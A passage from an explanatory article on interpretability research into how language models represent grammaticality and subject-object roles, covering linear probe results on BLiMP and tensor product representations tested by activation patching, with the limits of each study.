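and labels a new sentence grammatical if its centred vector $x$ satisfies $\theta^\top x>0$.

They computed $\theta$ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 percentage points on 13 per cent of the 67 datasets for the smallest model and 94 per cent for the largest. Beating those probes doesn't imply high accuracy, and in the five strongest models, accuracy on English averaged about 67 per cent.

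Several controls suggest that the direction represents grammaticality. The probes detected no difference at the word just before the error, where both sentences of a pair are still grammatical. To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. Implausible sentences, in which verbs take the wrong kinds of subject or object, reduced accuracy by only about 1 point on average. In the Llama models, a direction computed from English also worked for most datasets in other languages.

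This is some evidence of grammatical knowledge beyond word meaning, but not of syntax trees. A model could detect that "guests" and "donates" don't agree without representing the structure of the rest of the sentence. Li and Kim say they have not yet established a link to syntactic representations, and they plan to repeat the tests with nonsense words. They also didn't test whether changing the direction changes the model's output.

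### Who does what to whom

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did intervene. They propose that a model stores a sentence by binding each word, the filler, to a role such as subject. If the vector were only a sum of word vectors, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would be identical. In a tensor product representation, each word's vector $f$ is first combined with a role vector $r$ by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other:

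$$f_{\text{actor}}\otimes r_{\text{subj}}+f_{\text{see}}\otimes r_{\text{verb}}+f_{\text{chef}}\otimes r_{\text{obj}}.$$

Swapping the actor and the chef now changes the sum. If the role vectors are linearly independent, multiplying the sum by a suitable vector cancels the other roles and leaves only the subject. That operation is linear, which would explain why linear probes can identify subjects. After a linear transformation, such sums accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in three large language models' vectors. Zhang and McCoy also built probes directly from the fitted representation, and these were about as accurate as trained probes.

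For the intervention, Zhang and McCoy gave the models a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the", where the expected next word is "linguist". In ordinary activation patching, a researcher copies a vector from a run about the linguist into a run about an actor. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the new vector by swapping the filler in the subject role. The effects of the two methods across layers and positions correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.

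The models' answers therefore depend on something that these representations describe well, but it may not be syntax. Every sentence in the experiment follows a template in which the subject is the first noun, so a role called "first noun" would fit the data equally well. The prompt is also easy to complete without grammar, because the linguist is the only person mentioned apart from the student. Testing whether the models use syntax would require sentences in which the subject is sometimes the second noun, and questions that a model can answer only by identifying the subject. Zhang and McCoy leave structures that vary, including syntax trees, to future work.
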